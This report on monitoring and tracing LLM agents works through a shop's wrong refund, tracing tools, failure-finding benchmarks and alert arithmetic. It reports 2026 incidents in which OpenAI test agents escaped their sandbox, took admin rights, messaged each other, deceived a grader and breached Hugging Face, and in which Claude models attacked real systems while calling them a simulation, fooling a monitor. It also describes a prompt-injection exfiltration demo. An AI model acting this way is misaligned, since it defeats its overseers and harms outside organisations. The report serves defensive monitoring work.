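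A gateway is one way to do this, and a gateway to the tools can also block calls. But it misses any call that takes another route, and it logs each call under whatever identity the agent presents. OpenAI's test agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal store of software packages and found ways to get to the internet through it. Many test runs also shared one set of credentials for the store, and shared credentials make any log harder to interpret. If the shop's refund agent and voucher agent used the same key for the payment service, the service's log couldn't show which of them had paid the £600. Giving each agent its own key would solve this with little effort.

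### Tracing an agent from the operating system

AgentSight, an open-source research tool built by Zheng and colleagues, records an agent's activity without changing the agent's code. It uses eBPF, a Linux kernel feature that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel.

1. One set of probes attaches to the functions that encrypt and decrypt network traffic. This gives AgentSight the prompts and the model's responses as readable text.
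2. Another set records the programs that the agent starts, the files it opens and the connections it makes. AgentSight follows every program that the agent's process starts, and every program those start in turn. It filters out everything else before the data leaves the kernel.
3. AgentSight links actions to model responses. It checks which process an action came from, whether the action followed a response within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether both contain the same file name, web address or command.
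4. A second language model reads the linked events and judges whether they fit the agent's task.

Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on three tasks with and without AgentSight.

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Write code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compile a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

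The average overhead is 2.9%, which most companies would accept. The team measured its own tool on one server, with three runs per setting, and doesn't report how much the runs varied. The 0.32-second difference in the last row could easily be due to chance. The figures are running times, so they exclude the cost of the second model.

In one demonstration, hidden instructions on a web page led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and a second model flagged them as inconsistent with the agent's stated goal. A trace from inside the agent could have shown only successful commands. This was a single planted attack, and the paper gives no rate of missed attacks or false alarms.

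The method suits agents that can run arbitrary commands. It would add very little for the refund agent, because the kernel-level records would show ordinary connections to the model and the shop's usual services, and the intercepted prompts would match what a model gateway already stores. A company also has to control the machine, which rules out agents on a vendor's servers.

On 19 July, OpenAI's test agents gained full administrator rights on the machine beneath their environment. A program with those rights can usually switch off the machine's own monitoring, so Zheng and colleagues go too far, at least for the most capable agents, in calling the points where AgentSight collects data tamper-proof. Operating system records are safer if they are sent immediately to a separate system. Both OpenAI and Anthropic report that they are expanding monitoring at the operating system level.

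### Records at the receiving end

The system that an agent acts on has the best evidence of what happened. An agent may claim to have paid a refund, but if no payment took place, the payment service will have no entry for it.

These records are much weaker on who was responsible and why. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the attack but didn't know which model was behind it. Establishing what had happened also required OpenAI's records. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack, and had come across the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

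The shop can make this link in advance. If the harness sends the run identifier with each refund request and the payment service stores it, an accountant who queries the £600 can go straight to the run that caused it.

### Reasoning that the trace leaves out or gets wrong

Many models write working text, called a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. Someone reviewing the refund run might look there first to find out why the agent selected order B.

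Companies that use LLM agents often can't read the model's reasoning, because several providers return only a summary of it or nothing at all. A monitoring tool can't store text that the provider never sends. OpenAI gave METR's investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, which ordinary customers don't get. For intellectual property reasons, it let them publish only 30 excerpts of raw reasoning, and they had to paraphrase the rest.

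Even the complete text may not contain the real cause. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described the real internet as part of a simulation. Anthropic concluded that the models had attacked real targets largely because of this false belief.

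In a later, more thorough assessment, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Its researchers had restarted the most serious run, by Claude Mythos 5, from various points and edited the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the targets were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same tool outputs without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

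Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's chain of thought after a run. The monitors caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude wrongly that the environment was simulated and no real harm was occurring.

OpenAI's experience with recorded reasoning has been better. Its post on long-horizon models describes a long-running internal model that worked around a security scanner and wrote, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was doing so. The agents in the Hugging Face incident also wrote in their reasoning that they were trying to deceive the automated grader. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of reasoning and actions would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

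These findings are compatible. Text in which a model writes that it is evading a control is strong evidence of a problem, but an innocent explanation is only weak evidence that all is well. A monitor should therefore be able to raise an alarm based on the model's actions alone.

The shop could use a small version of Anthropic's test. If the agent wrote that it chose order B because it "matches the returned item", a developer could rerun the case several times with the two orders listed the other way round. If the agent then usually refunded order A, it was probably choosing by position in the list rather than for the reason it gave.

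### Causes outside the run

A trace covers one run, but a mistake can start in a much earlier one. Suppose the shop's agent keeps notes on customers. In March, a customer asks to return the laptop, and the agent saves the note "returning order B". She decides to keep the laptop, but nobody deletes the note. In June she sends back the headphones, and the agent reads the note and refunds £600 for the laptop. The June trace may include the note, but not when the agent wrote it or what the customer had said. If the shop deletes traces after 90 days, the March trace may already be gone. Storing a date and a run identifier with each note would at least show a reviewer that the note was three months old.

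The same thing can happen within a long run. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the harness may replace the older part with a summary. If the summary omits the word "headphones", the agent may go wrong a hundred steps later. A reviewer can find the cause only if the trace contains the exact prompt of every model call, including the summary.

According to OpenAI's report, on 19 July agents in a separate evaluation found material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access. Someone reading only the later run's records would have seen the agents use this material but not who had put it there.

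Work that passes to another firm's agent creates a similar gap. If the shop's agent asks a courier's agent whether a parcel has come back, the shop's trace contains only the question and the answer "Yes". Any evidence of whether the courier's agent checked a scan or guessed would be in the courier's records. The two firms could link their traces, but the courier would have to agree to share spans that may include other customers' details. The shop may do better to require the courier by contract to keep its records for an agreed period and give each answer a reference number.

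Anthropic's incidents show how easily a problem can go unnoticed when two companies share responsibility. The incidents happened in environments that Irregular, an outside evaluation partner, had built. Neither company knew about the open internet connection until Anthropic reviewed the transcripts. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its earlier monitoring work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It now asks partners who test its models with reduced safeguards to monitor each run continuously.

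Some agents have no trace because nobody registered them. An employee may set one up with a company card and a key from a model provider. Invoices, network logs and unfamiliar accounts in business systems can reveal it. A gateway will too, but only if the company blocks every other route to the providers. Agents may also create accounts themselves. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had set up, none of which would have been on a list of accounts staff had requested.

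Even a company that has the transcripts may not know which ones to search. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, but it had overlooked another set that contained a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. METR's team also started with incomplete transcripts. It returned to OpenAI twice, partly to get a more complete set, and still reports that a small share of the activity was missing.

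### Runs that sampling drops

If a company samples its traces by keeping each run with probability *r*, independently of the others, and a fault occurs in *k* runs, the chance that it keeps none of the faulty runs is

(1 − r)^k

With 10% sampling and three faulty runs, the chance that none of the faulty runs is recorded is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73%.

| Share of runs kept | 1 faulty run | 3 faulty runs | 10 faulty runs | 29 faulty runs |
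|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 0.1% | Almost 0% |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 35% | 5% |
| 1% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 75% |

At 10% sampling, a fault has to occur 29 times before the company has a 95% chance of keeping at least one example. If a fault occurs in three runs, the chance of keeping exactly one of them is 24%, and the chance of keeping two or three is under 3%, so a reviewer who finds one example will usually have no sign that the fault occurred in other runs.

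Sampling leaves more traces incomplete if each program's spans are sampled separately. If the web server, the agent and the order service each kept 10% of their spans independently, the shop would have all three parts of a trace for only one run in a thousand. The header that carries the trace identifier can also carry the sampling decision, which prevents this if every program follows it.

The shop should also keep every run that moves money, because keeping every error and every slow run doesn't help with silent failures. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 runs a week, and 400 include a refund. Keeping all 400 and 10% of the other 9,600 gives 1,360 runs, compared with 1,000 under plain 10% sampling. The shop would use about a third more storage and have a record of every refund. It would still lose most of the runs in which the agent gave a customer wrong information.

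This rule requires the shop to decide after the agent has chosen its tools, so the monitoring system has to hold all the spans until then. That is easy for a refund that takes seconds, but harder for runs like those in Anthropic's incidents, which lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours.

Storing every transcript and reviewing only some is much safer than storing only some. Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, which helps explain why it missed the incidents at the time. But it had kept the rest, so it could review them later. The fourth incident took place in January 2026 and Anthropic found it in August, at least six months later. UiPath's default retention limit of 90 days and LangSmith's of 180 would both have deleted the trace by then, unless someone had exported it or otherwise kept it.

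### How the 2026 incidents came to light

The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents are among the best-documented cases of agents acting outside their limits without anyone intending it. The developers' reports date most of the events, which shows how long detection took, and they also identify the records it relied on.

| What happened | Who noticed | From which record | After how long |
|---|---|---|---|
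| OpenAI's agents began leaving each other messages in the package store, 12 May | An internal OpenAI team | Not specified | About two weeks |
| Agents took over the package store, 26 June | OpenAI's incident responders | A network alert on 27 June, then an alert about an outage on 5 July | One day to the first alert, nine to recognise the takeover |
| Agents entered Hugging Face's live systems, 11 July | Hugging Face | Its own systems' records | Five days at most |
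| The same intrusion | OpenAI | An alert about unusual identity activity on 19 July, then a comparison with Hugging Face's findings | Nine days |
| Claude models broke into three organisations' systems, from April | Anthropic | Evaluation transcripts | About three months for the earliest |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems, January | Anthropic | Transcripts that its first search had missed | Six to eight months |

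OpenAI had several chances to find the problem earlier, but staff didn't recognize the significance of the records they had. After the alert on 27 June, responders traced the activity to a security evaluation and saw that agents were using the package store as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, staff shut down the store after finding that agents had taken it over, but evaluations resumed two days later. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand the significance of the messages between agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

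Hugging Face had less information but was quicker. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack by the time it disclosed the breach on 16 July, but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI publicly identified its models as responsible five days later.

All of OpenAI's dated alerts came from ordinary infrastructure records: network traffic, an outage and identity logs. None came from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI already monitored chains of thought, but mainly when staff used its models to write code, and much less in research runs like these. DevOps vendors could fairly cite these alerts as evidence for their approach.

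In Anthropic's incidents, by contrast, only the transcripts revealed what had happened. Claude used an internet connection that someone had left open, so it didn't have to break through a barrier that might have set off an alarm. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either. Anthropic searched the transcripts because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident two days earlier. In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar objects that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic's admission that it reviewed only samples largely supports that criticism, although it did begin its search promptly after OpenAI's disclosure.

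The £600 refund resembles Anthropic's case more than OpenAI's, because the agent had permission to issue refunds and so broke no barrier.

Both companies say their new monitors would have done better. OpenAI estimates that its monitor would have given more than a day's warning, and Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour from its incidents. The companies ran these tests themselves, on incidents they had already studied, so the results are weak evidence of how the monitors would handle an unfamiliar failure.

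All of these events took place in testing or training, so they can't be used to estimate how often a shop's agent will misbehave. The companies had switched off safeguards that customers normally get, and most of the agents had instructions to attack something. Some of OpenAI's tasks appear to have been impossible. The evaluation has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI found that agents using ChatGPT's harness and instructions could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Anthropic also considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The gaps in monitoring are easier to generalise, because any company can leave a type of run unmonitored or misread an early alert.

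### What each family of tools covers

The table below assumes that developers have already connected the agent to the tool. "Design" means the family records the event because of how its tools work. "Set-up" means recording it depends on settings, extra code or permissions. "Outside" means the company needs a record from somewhere else. The RPA column describes UiPath, and other platforms may differ. In-house systems have no column because nearly everything they record depends on what the company chose to build.

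| Event | RPA platform | DevOps monitoring tool | MLOps platform | Purpose-built tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, end and technical status of a run | Design | Design | Design | Design |
| Messages, tool arguments and results | Design, though staff need permission to view them | Set-up: content capture is often off | Design | Design |
| A custom function in the agent's code | Set-up | Set-up | Set-up | Set-up |
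| A database fault behind a tool call | Outside | Design, if the tool already monitors the service | Outside | Outside, unless the service sends its spans there too |
| Programs and files that a shell command touches | Outside | Set-up: sensors on the machine | Outside | Outside |
| Reasoning that the provider withholds | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| The origin of an old note in the agent's memory | Set-up | Set-up | Set-up | Set-up |
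| Steps inside another firm's agent | Outside | Outside, unless the firm shares its spans | Outside | Outside, unless the firm shares its spans |
| An agent that nobody registered | Outside | Set-up: network monitoring | Outside | Set-up: a compulsory gateway |
| An ordinary-looking run from eight months ago | Set-up: export or feedback within 90 days | Set-up: sampling and retention | Set-up: retention | Set-up: sampling and retention |

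## Whether failures can be found in the records

Even a complete trace helps only if a person or a program can tell from it that the run went wrong. One way to look for bad runs is to learn what normal runs look like and flag unusual paths. Vendors can sell the same detector to every customer because nobody has to define a correct outcome, such as a correct refund, first. But agents' paths vary a great deal even when nothing is wrong.

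### Unusual paths

In *Beyond Black-Box Benchmarking* (2025), Moshkovich, Mulian and colleagues measured this variation at IBM. They built an agent that solves arithmetic expressions by splitting them into smaller ones, and ran it five times on each of 50 inputs. They drew each run as a graph of its tasks and compared the graphs by edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns one graph into another.

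Suppose one refund run goes from account to orders to refund, and another checks the returns policy before the refund. Turning the first graph into the second takes four changes: add the policy check, remove the link from orders to refund, and add a link on each side of the new step. Five runs of one input make ten pairs, so the average distance for that input is

(1 ÷ 10) × Σ distance(run *i*, run *j*), over all pairs with *i* < *j*

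The researchers reported the spread of each measure as a coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. They also ran the experiment on word problems.

| Measure | Variation on plain arithmetic | Variation on word problems |
|---|---|---|
| Path | 63% | 64% |
| Model calls | 45% | 43% |
| Running time | 45% | 46% |
| Cost | 43% | 42% |
| Accuracy | 0% | 19% |

The 63% shows that the path varied widely while accuracy didn't vary at all, though it doesn't mean that 63% of the steps changed. The columns also show that accuracy became much less stable on word problems, while the variation in path, cost and time hardly changed. An alarm for changed paths would have fired on many harmless runs and missed the £600 refund, where the agent took the usual path but refunded the wrong order.

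The experiment used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and a single demonstration program, so the percentages may be quite different for current agents. Zero variation in accuracy shows only that the results were consistent, since five identical wrong answers would also have zero variation.

Alarms for mistakes inside a run have a similar weakness. The IBM team published 30 logs from the calculator, with a list of the faults in each. The calculator gave the right answer in 21 runs, but only seven logs were free of faults. An alarm for every internal fault would have flagged 23 runs, of which 14 ended in the right answer and nine in a wrong one.

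*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that use features such as the length of a run and the links between its steps. Each detector's score is the chance that it ranks a random failed run above a random successful one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On 376 coding runs, the best detector with stable results scored about 0.82. Length was a good clue there because failed runs tended to be shorter. On 660 simulated customer-service runs, length barely helped predict the outcome, and no detector scored above 0.67. The shop's agent does customer service, so the shop should expect the weaker result.

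Path alarms do work for some failures. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a study of 120 runs in which loops of repeated actions were a recurring fault, and a simple counter can detect these. Wang and colleagues propose another general signal, the probabilities a model assigned to its own words. If the model had rated "order B" only slightly more likely than "order A" at step 5, the harness could have sent the refund to an employee. This data is easiest to collect for companies that run open models themselves. The signal would miss cases where the model was confident but wrong.

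### How an LLM judge grades a run

An LLM judge can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did. To grade a final answer, a program sends the judge the customer's message, the agent's answer, optionally a reference answer, and a question such as "Did the agent refund the item the customer returned?" The judge returns a verdict, usually with a reason, and the program stores both with the trace.

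To grade a whole trace, the program also sends the tool calls and their results. It can send everything at once, or go through the run step by step until the judge reports a mistake. It can also use a binary search, in which the judge repeatedly narrows the run to the half that contains the mistake. This takes about seven questions for a 100-step run. Zhao and colleagues found that the alternatives rarely beat sending everything at once.

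Judges have known biases towards longer answers, the first of two answers, and text from their own model. A team comparing two versions of its agent can test for the order bias by swapping the answers and running the judge again. A judge can also accept the agent's own explanation, as Anthropic's monitor did when it missed the Mythos 5 incident, and this is probably a more serious problem for silent failures.

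A judge's reported accuracy can also be misleading if the same model helped decide the right answers. In one of Zhao and colleagues' datasets, a tool permission counted as excessive only if two models agreed that it was. Either of those models would therefore have found every excessive permission if tested, so the researchers tested a third. A buyer told that a vendor's judge is 95% accurate should ask who or what labelled the test runs.

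### Finding the faulty step

Several benchmarks test whether models can find mistakes in traces. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) contains 148 traces from agents that answered research questions or fixed software bugs, recorded in a format based on OpenTelemetry's. Four annotators with software experience marked 841 errors, nearly six per trace. The team works for Patronus AI, which sells evaluation tools and so benefits if general models look inadequate.

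A model got full credit for an error only if it named both the type of error and the span where it occurred. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, scoring 18% on the research traces and 5% on the coding traces. When it only had to give the location, it scored 55% and 24%. A developer looking for the mistake in a refund run cares more about the location than the type, so the low combined scores understate how useful the models were.

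The length of the traces was a large part of the problem. The average research trace had about 287,000 tokens and the average coding trace about 617,000. Three of the eight models couldn't process the coding traces at all, and scores fell as traces grew longer. The refund run is far shorter, so a judge would have an easier task.

*TRAIL* also shows that a strict judge could report many minor faults. Formatting mistakes and ignored instructions made up 42% of the errors, and nearly half of these had little effect on the run. A shop that asked a judge to list every error might have to search through many minor formatting faults to find a wrong refund.

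Who&When, another benchmark from 2025, contains 184 failed tasks. According to *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), the logs come from 127 systems in which several agents work together. People labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, which is the one that would have prevented the failure if corrected. *AgenTracer* reported that the accuracy of leading reasoning models was generally below 10%. Its small model, trained on runs with planted faults, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet by up to 18.18%.

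Models have improved a lot since then, but the strongest models of 2026 still miss the decisive step in about half of the runs tested. Zhao and colleagues gave 126 of the Who&When runs to eleven judges. GPT-5.5 named the decisive step in 45% of them, compared with 21% for the best method that didn't use a language model and 12% for random guessing. In separate repeated tests, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50%.

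Live monitoring is harder than this test because the judges saw only failed runs and never had to decide whether anything was wrong. The runs must also have been short, since a random guess was right 12% of the time. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) tests models with and without the correct answer to the agent's task, because a developer investigating a live failure often doesn't have that answer.

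But some of the judges' apparent errors may be reasonable answers. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that labels for the decisive step are costly and often ambiguous. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the decisive step from the origin, which is the earliest step where the run went off course in a way that led to the failure. If the shop's agent had written "the customer is returning the laptop" at step 3 and selected order B at step 5, one annotator might choose step 3 and another step 5. A benchmark would mark one of them wrong, although a developer could start investigating from either step.

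*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) helps show where an automated search fails. Its method lists steps that look like errors, removes those that seem harmless or repaired, and chooses one of the rest. In 869 runs, the true step was still on the list at the final stage in 42% of cases, compared with 14% for a random list of the same size. On the Who&When runs, 62% of the method's failures happened at the first stage, because it never marked the true step as an error. Wrong decisions that look reasonable are the hardest to notice, and selecting order B looks reasonable unless one checks the customer's message.

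Cheaper statistical methods need many runs that someone has already identified as failed or successful. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes one that ranks agents by how their activity differs between the two groups. This could help LATAM Airlines find which of its specialist agents causes failures. It would do little for a company with only one agent, since that agent takes part in every run.

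Planted faults can make finding failures look much easier. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with small business tasks, the system, using deepseek-v4-flash, identified the exact faulty step in all 72 runs with a planted fault, whereas GPT-6 Astra scores about 50% on natural failures. Telling the repair system which step was at fault raised the share of fully successful runs only from 85.4% to 87.5%, a gain of two runs out of 96 that could easily be chance.

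### Why most alerts can be false

A judge can be right about most runs and still produce mostly false alerts, because faulty runs are rare. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 runs a day and 1% are faulty. A judge that catches 90% of the faulty runs and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones would raise 90 correct alerts and 495 false ones a day.

- There are 100 faulty runs, and the judge flags 90 of them.
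- There are 9,900 sound runs, and the judge flags 495 of them.
- The company receives 585 alerts, of which 90, or 15%, are real.

In general, if *b* is the share of runs that are faulty, *c* the share of faulty runs that the judge catches, and *f* the share of sound runs that it wrongly flags, then

share of alerts that are real = *bc* ÷ (*bc* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The table shows what different checks would produce on the same 10,000 runs. All the rates are assumptions.

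| Check | Faults caught | Sound runs flagged | Real alerts | False alerts | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge above | 90% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| A judge that misses nothing | 100% | 5% | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| A judge with fewer false alarms | 90% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| A narrow rule | 50% | 0.1% | 50 | 10 | 83% |

Catching every fault barely raises the share of alerts that are real, while cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% triples it. The narrow rule misses half the faults, but most of its alerts are real. A company with too few reviewers to open all 585 of the judge's alerts may find more wrong refunds with the narrow rule.

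A second judge could recheck the alerts. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 106 alerts would remain, 77% of them real. But independence is a strong assumption, because two judges that use the same model will often make the same mistake about the same run. The second then adds cost without removing many false alerts.

The number of alerts is also a poor measure of how often the agent fails. A manager who counted 585 alerts in 10,000 runs might report a failure rate of nearly 6%, when the true rate is 1%. If the company knows the judge's error rates, it can correct for them:

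true rate = (alert rate − *f*) ÷ (*c* − *f*) = (0.0585 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01

So a judge that is bad at picking out individual failed runs can still help estimate how common failures are. But the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the judge's assumed false-alarm rate. If the judge flags 4.5% of sound runs rather than 5%, the same 585 alerts imply a failure rate of 1.6%.

A random sample of 500 runs is too small to measure the judge's catch rate, because it would contain only about five faulty runs. A judge that catches 90% of faults would catch all five 59% of the time, but one that catches only 70% would do so 17% of the time, so a perfect score on five faults is weak evidence of a high catch rate. The shop should collect known wrong refunds from complaints and audits until it has enough to measure that rate. It can use the random sample to measure false alarms, since nearly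 all of those runs are sound.

### Rules, judges and the state of the business system

At least one study has directly compared fixed rules with an LLM judge. Zhao and colleagues used both to flag unneeded tools and permissions in 1,187 agent configurations. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of problems found. The judge scored 0.70, a set of five keyword rules scored about 0.65, and flagging everything scored 0.60. The judge's lead over the rules was small but unlikely to be due to chance. The study checked configurations before any run, so it is only indirect evidence about finding failures in traces.

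An LLM judge can interpret wording that nobody anticipated, such as "please refund the ones that hurt my ears", but a rule is cheaper and more consistent, and its owner can see exactly why it fired.

Judges and rules both depend on the standard they apply. *TRACE* (2026) includes a planted fault in which an agent's instructions allow standard approval for invoices under $50,000, although current policy sets the limit at $25,000. The agent therefore sends a $45,000 invoice for standard approval instead of to procurement. A judge that used the agent's instructions as its standard could approve this, because the agent followed them. A rule with the $25,000 limit would stop the invoice, but it would become outdated if the policy changed again and nobody updated it.

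A company can also check the business system directly instead of the trace. The shop could compare each day's refunds with the payments and returns in its databases. This check also raises false alarms, for instance when a returned parcel has arrived but nobody has scanned it yet.

Checking only the final state misses harmful actions that the agent later reversed, as in many of the finished runs that Wang and colleagues repaired. The shop would therefore need to check its systems' history as well as their current contents.

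The following constructed cases show how the checks complement one another.

| Mistake | Fixed rule on tool calls | LLM judge with the full trace | Check on the business system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds the laptop when the customer returned headphones | Finds it if the customer named an amount | Can find it from the customer's message | Finds it if the warehouse has no laptop return |
| Tells a customer the wrong deadline for returns | Misses it, since the agent used no tool | Can find it if the judge has the current policy | Misses it, since no record changed |
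| Claims a refund that never took place | Finds it if a rule compares the closing message with the tool calls | Can find it from the missing tool call | Finds it, since there is no payment |
| Cancels the wrong order, then restores it | Finds it if a rule covers cancellations | Can find it from the sequence of calls | Finds it in the history but not in the final state |
| Refunds a customer who lied about a fault | Misses it | Usually misses it | Misses it until someone inspects the item |

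For an agent that moves money, checks on the business system and a few fixed rules should come first, because their alerts are more likely to be real than a judge's. A judge is most useful for checking what the agent tells people, since there is often no database entry to compare that with. The shop can ask the judge narrow questions and treat its answers as a reason to look at a run.

### Tests of competing tools

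This evidence doesn't show which family of products finds the most failures. No one appears to have published a test of an RPA platform, a DevOps tool, an MLOps platform and a purpose-built tool on the same agent runs with known faults. Zhao and colleagues compared 72 methods, but these were models, rules and research detectors, not commercial products. They note that AgentTelemetry, another benchmark, compares telemetry formats and doesn't score the methods that use the telemetry.

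In the closest thing to a product test, Moshkovich and colleagues at IBM ran TAMAS, the company's own analysis tool, on their 30 calculator logs. Its summary matched the known faults and measurements in 60% of them. TAMAS couldn't detect cases in which the calculator rejected its own correct result, and it returned empty reports when the input contained a syntax error. IBM wrote the agent, the answers and the tool, so the test wasn't independent, and no competitor took part. The team invited other vendors to try the same logs.

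Researchers have built much of what a wider test needs. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, present a tool that produces OpenTelemetry traces and injects faults at chosen points in the same run. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) injects faults into tools, models, guardrails, agents and the messages between agents, then removes the labels and tests whether a diagnostic method can find the fault from the telemetry. A vendor-neutral laboratory could send such traces to several commercial products at once.

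Until someone does, a buyer can run a small trial modeled on *Who&When Pro*, a benchmark of 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), *Who&When Pro* introduced one controlled error into each successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. The benchmark's own description adds that the successful run was replayed exactly up to the error. The shop could do this with past refunds and a test payment service, switching order A to order B at step 5 and letting the agent continue. It would then send the same traces to each product, mixed with many more sound runs so that the trial also measures false alarms.

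Planted faults must not be identifiable by anything except the fault itself. In one of Zhao and colleagues' datasets, the permission an agent needed always came first in the list, so a rule based only on order found all 510 unneeded permissions with no false alarms. The researchers also planted faults in recorded runs, found that a trivial check could detect the edits in one set, and refused to count either set as evidence. If the shop's altered runs all had the same date or came from the same test account, a product could get a perfect score from that detail alone, without detecting any wrong refunds.

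The shop should also give each vendor the same amount of time to set up its product, and record which checks the vendor had to write specially. Otherwise it may be comparing the vendors' engineers rather than their products. Small differences will mean little. With 20 planted faults, a product that finds 14 may be no better than one that finds 11. Even with 126 runs, Zhao and colleagues couldn't establish that GPT-5.5 was better than the next three models.

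## Whether people can act in time

Detecting a wrong refund helps most if someone can still stop it. In the refund run, the £600 payment probably followed the agent's request within a second or two, too quickly for anyone to read an alert and stop it.

### Four ways to step in

An approval comes before an action. The harness holds the refund, shows it to an employee and continues only if the employee agrees. This gives a person time to prevent an irreversible mistake, but the shop has to decide in advance which actions need approval and what happens if nobody answers. If the harness pays after an hour without a reply, a request that arrives on Friday evening will go through unread.

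An alert goes to a person while the agent keeps working. Alerts suit long runs, such as those in Anthropic's security tests, which lasted 10 hours or more. When an agent issues a refund in seconds, an alert can only help prevent the next mistake.

A stop can apply to one run or to every run of the agent. The shop can also withdraw the agent's key to the payment service, which works even if the harness no longer responds. But a badly timed stop can do harm. If someone stopped a clinic's scheduling agent after it had cancelled an appointment but before it had booked the replacement, the patient would be left without one.

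A review happens after the run. It can lead to a correction, an apology or a better prompt, but the shop may not get its £540 back.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains why emergency controls may fail for agents. An automatic kill switch needs a trigger, so someone has to foresee the dangerous event. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, and an irreversible action may leave none. A person with a stop button can respond to something nobody foresaw, but only if they are watching.

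### What each family of tools offers

| Family | Approval before an action | Alert during a run | Stop or rollback | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPA platform | Yes: UiPath's agents can pause until an employee decides | Job failures and escalations | Operators can stop a job | Traces with feedback |
| DevOps monitoring tool | Rarely, since spans usually arrive after the operation | Yes: it can page an engineer | Engineers can reinstall earlier software, usually with a separate tool | Searchable traces |
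| MLOps platform | Rarely | Drift alerts, which cover many runs | The team can return to an earlier model or prompt | Feedback, scores and test cases |
| Purpose-built tool | Some products can pause or block an agent | Alerts on scores, cost or errors, depending on the product | The team can return to an earlier prompt | Annotation queues, where people label traces |

RPA platforms have the clearest advantage in approvals, because many of their customers already have staff who deal with cases that robots can't finish. DevOps tools are better at alerting someone at night. A team sets a threshold and a rota, and the tool calls or messages the engineer on duty. If nobody responds within a few minutes, it can contact the next person. However, an engineer can misjudge an alert, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June when they advised that a run didn't need to be stopped.

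Rollback prevents further mistakes but doesn't reverse earlier ones. In an invented example from Artefact, a new prompt makes a sales agent confuse lost customers with promising ones, and the agent sends a cheerful message to someone who has already declined an offer. Restoring the old prompt couldn't recall that message. A company that rents its model also can't roll it back if the provider has withdrawn the old version.

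Purpose-built products differ widely in when they can act. In its 2025 profiles, Artefact describes Giskard as mainly a pre-release testing tool and notes that Ragas, an evaluation library, has no alerts of its own. Robust Intelligence's AI Firewall inspects inputs and outputs while the agent runs and can block attacks and data leaks. It might still let the £600 refund through, because that run involved no attack or data leak. A buyer should ask whether a "guardrail" can hold an action and whether it can apply the company's own rules.

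### Forty-nine hours of review a day

The LLM judge in the earlier example raised 585 alerts a day from 10,000 runs, of which 90 were real. If a person needs five minutes for each alert, the daily review takes

585 × 5 minutes = 2,925 minutes, or about 49 hours

Those 49 hours would take six people, each reviewing alerts for eight hours without a break. About 41 of the hours would go to false alerts. The next table applies the same five minutes to the other checks from that example.

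| Check | Alerts a day | Review time a day | Review time per real fault found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge above | 585 | 49 hours | 33 minutes |
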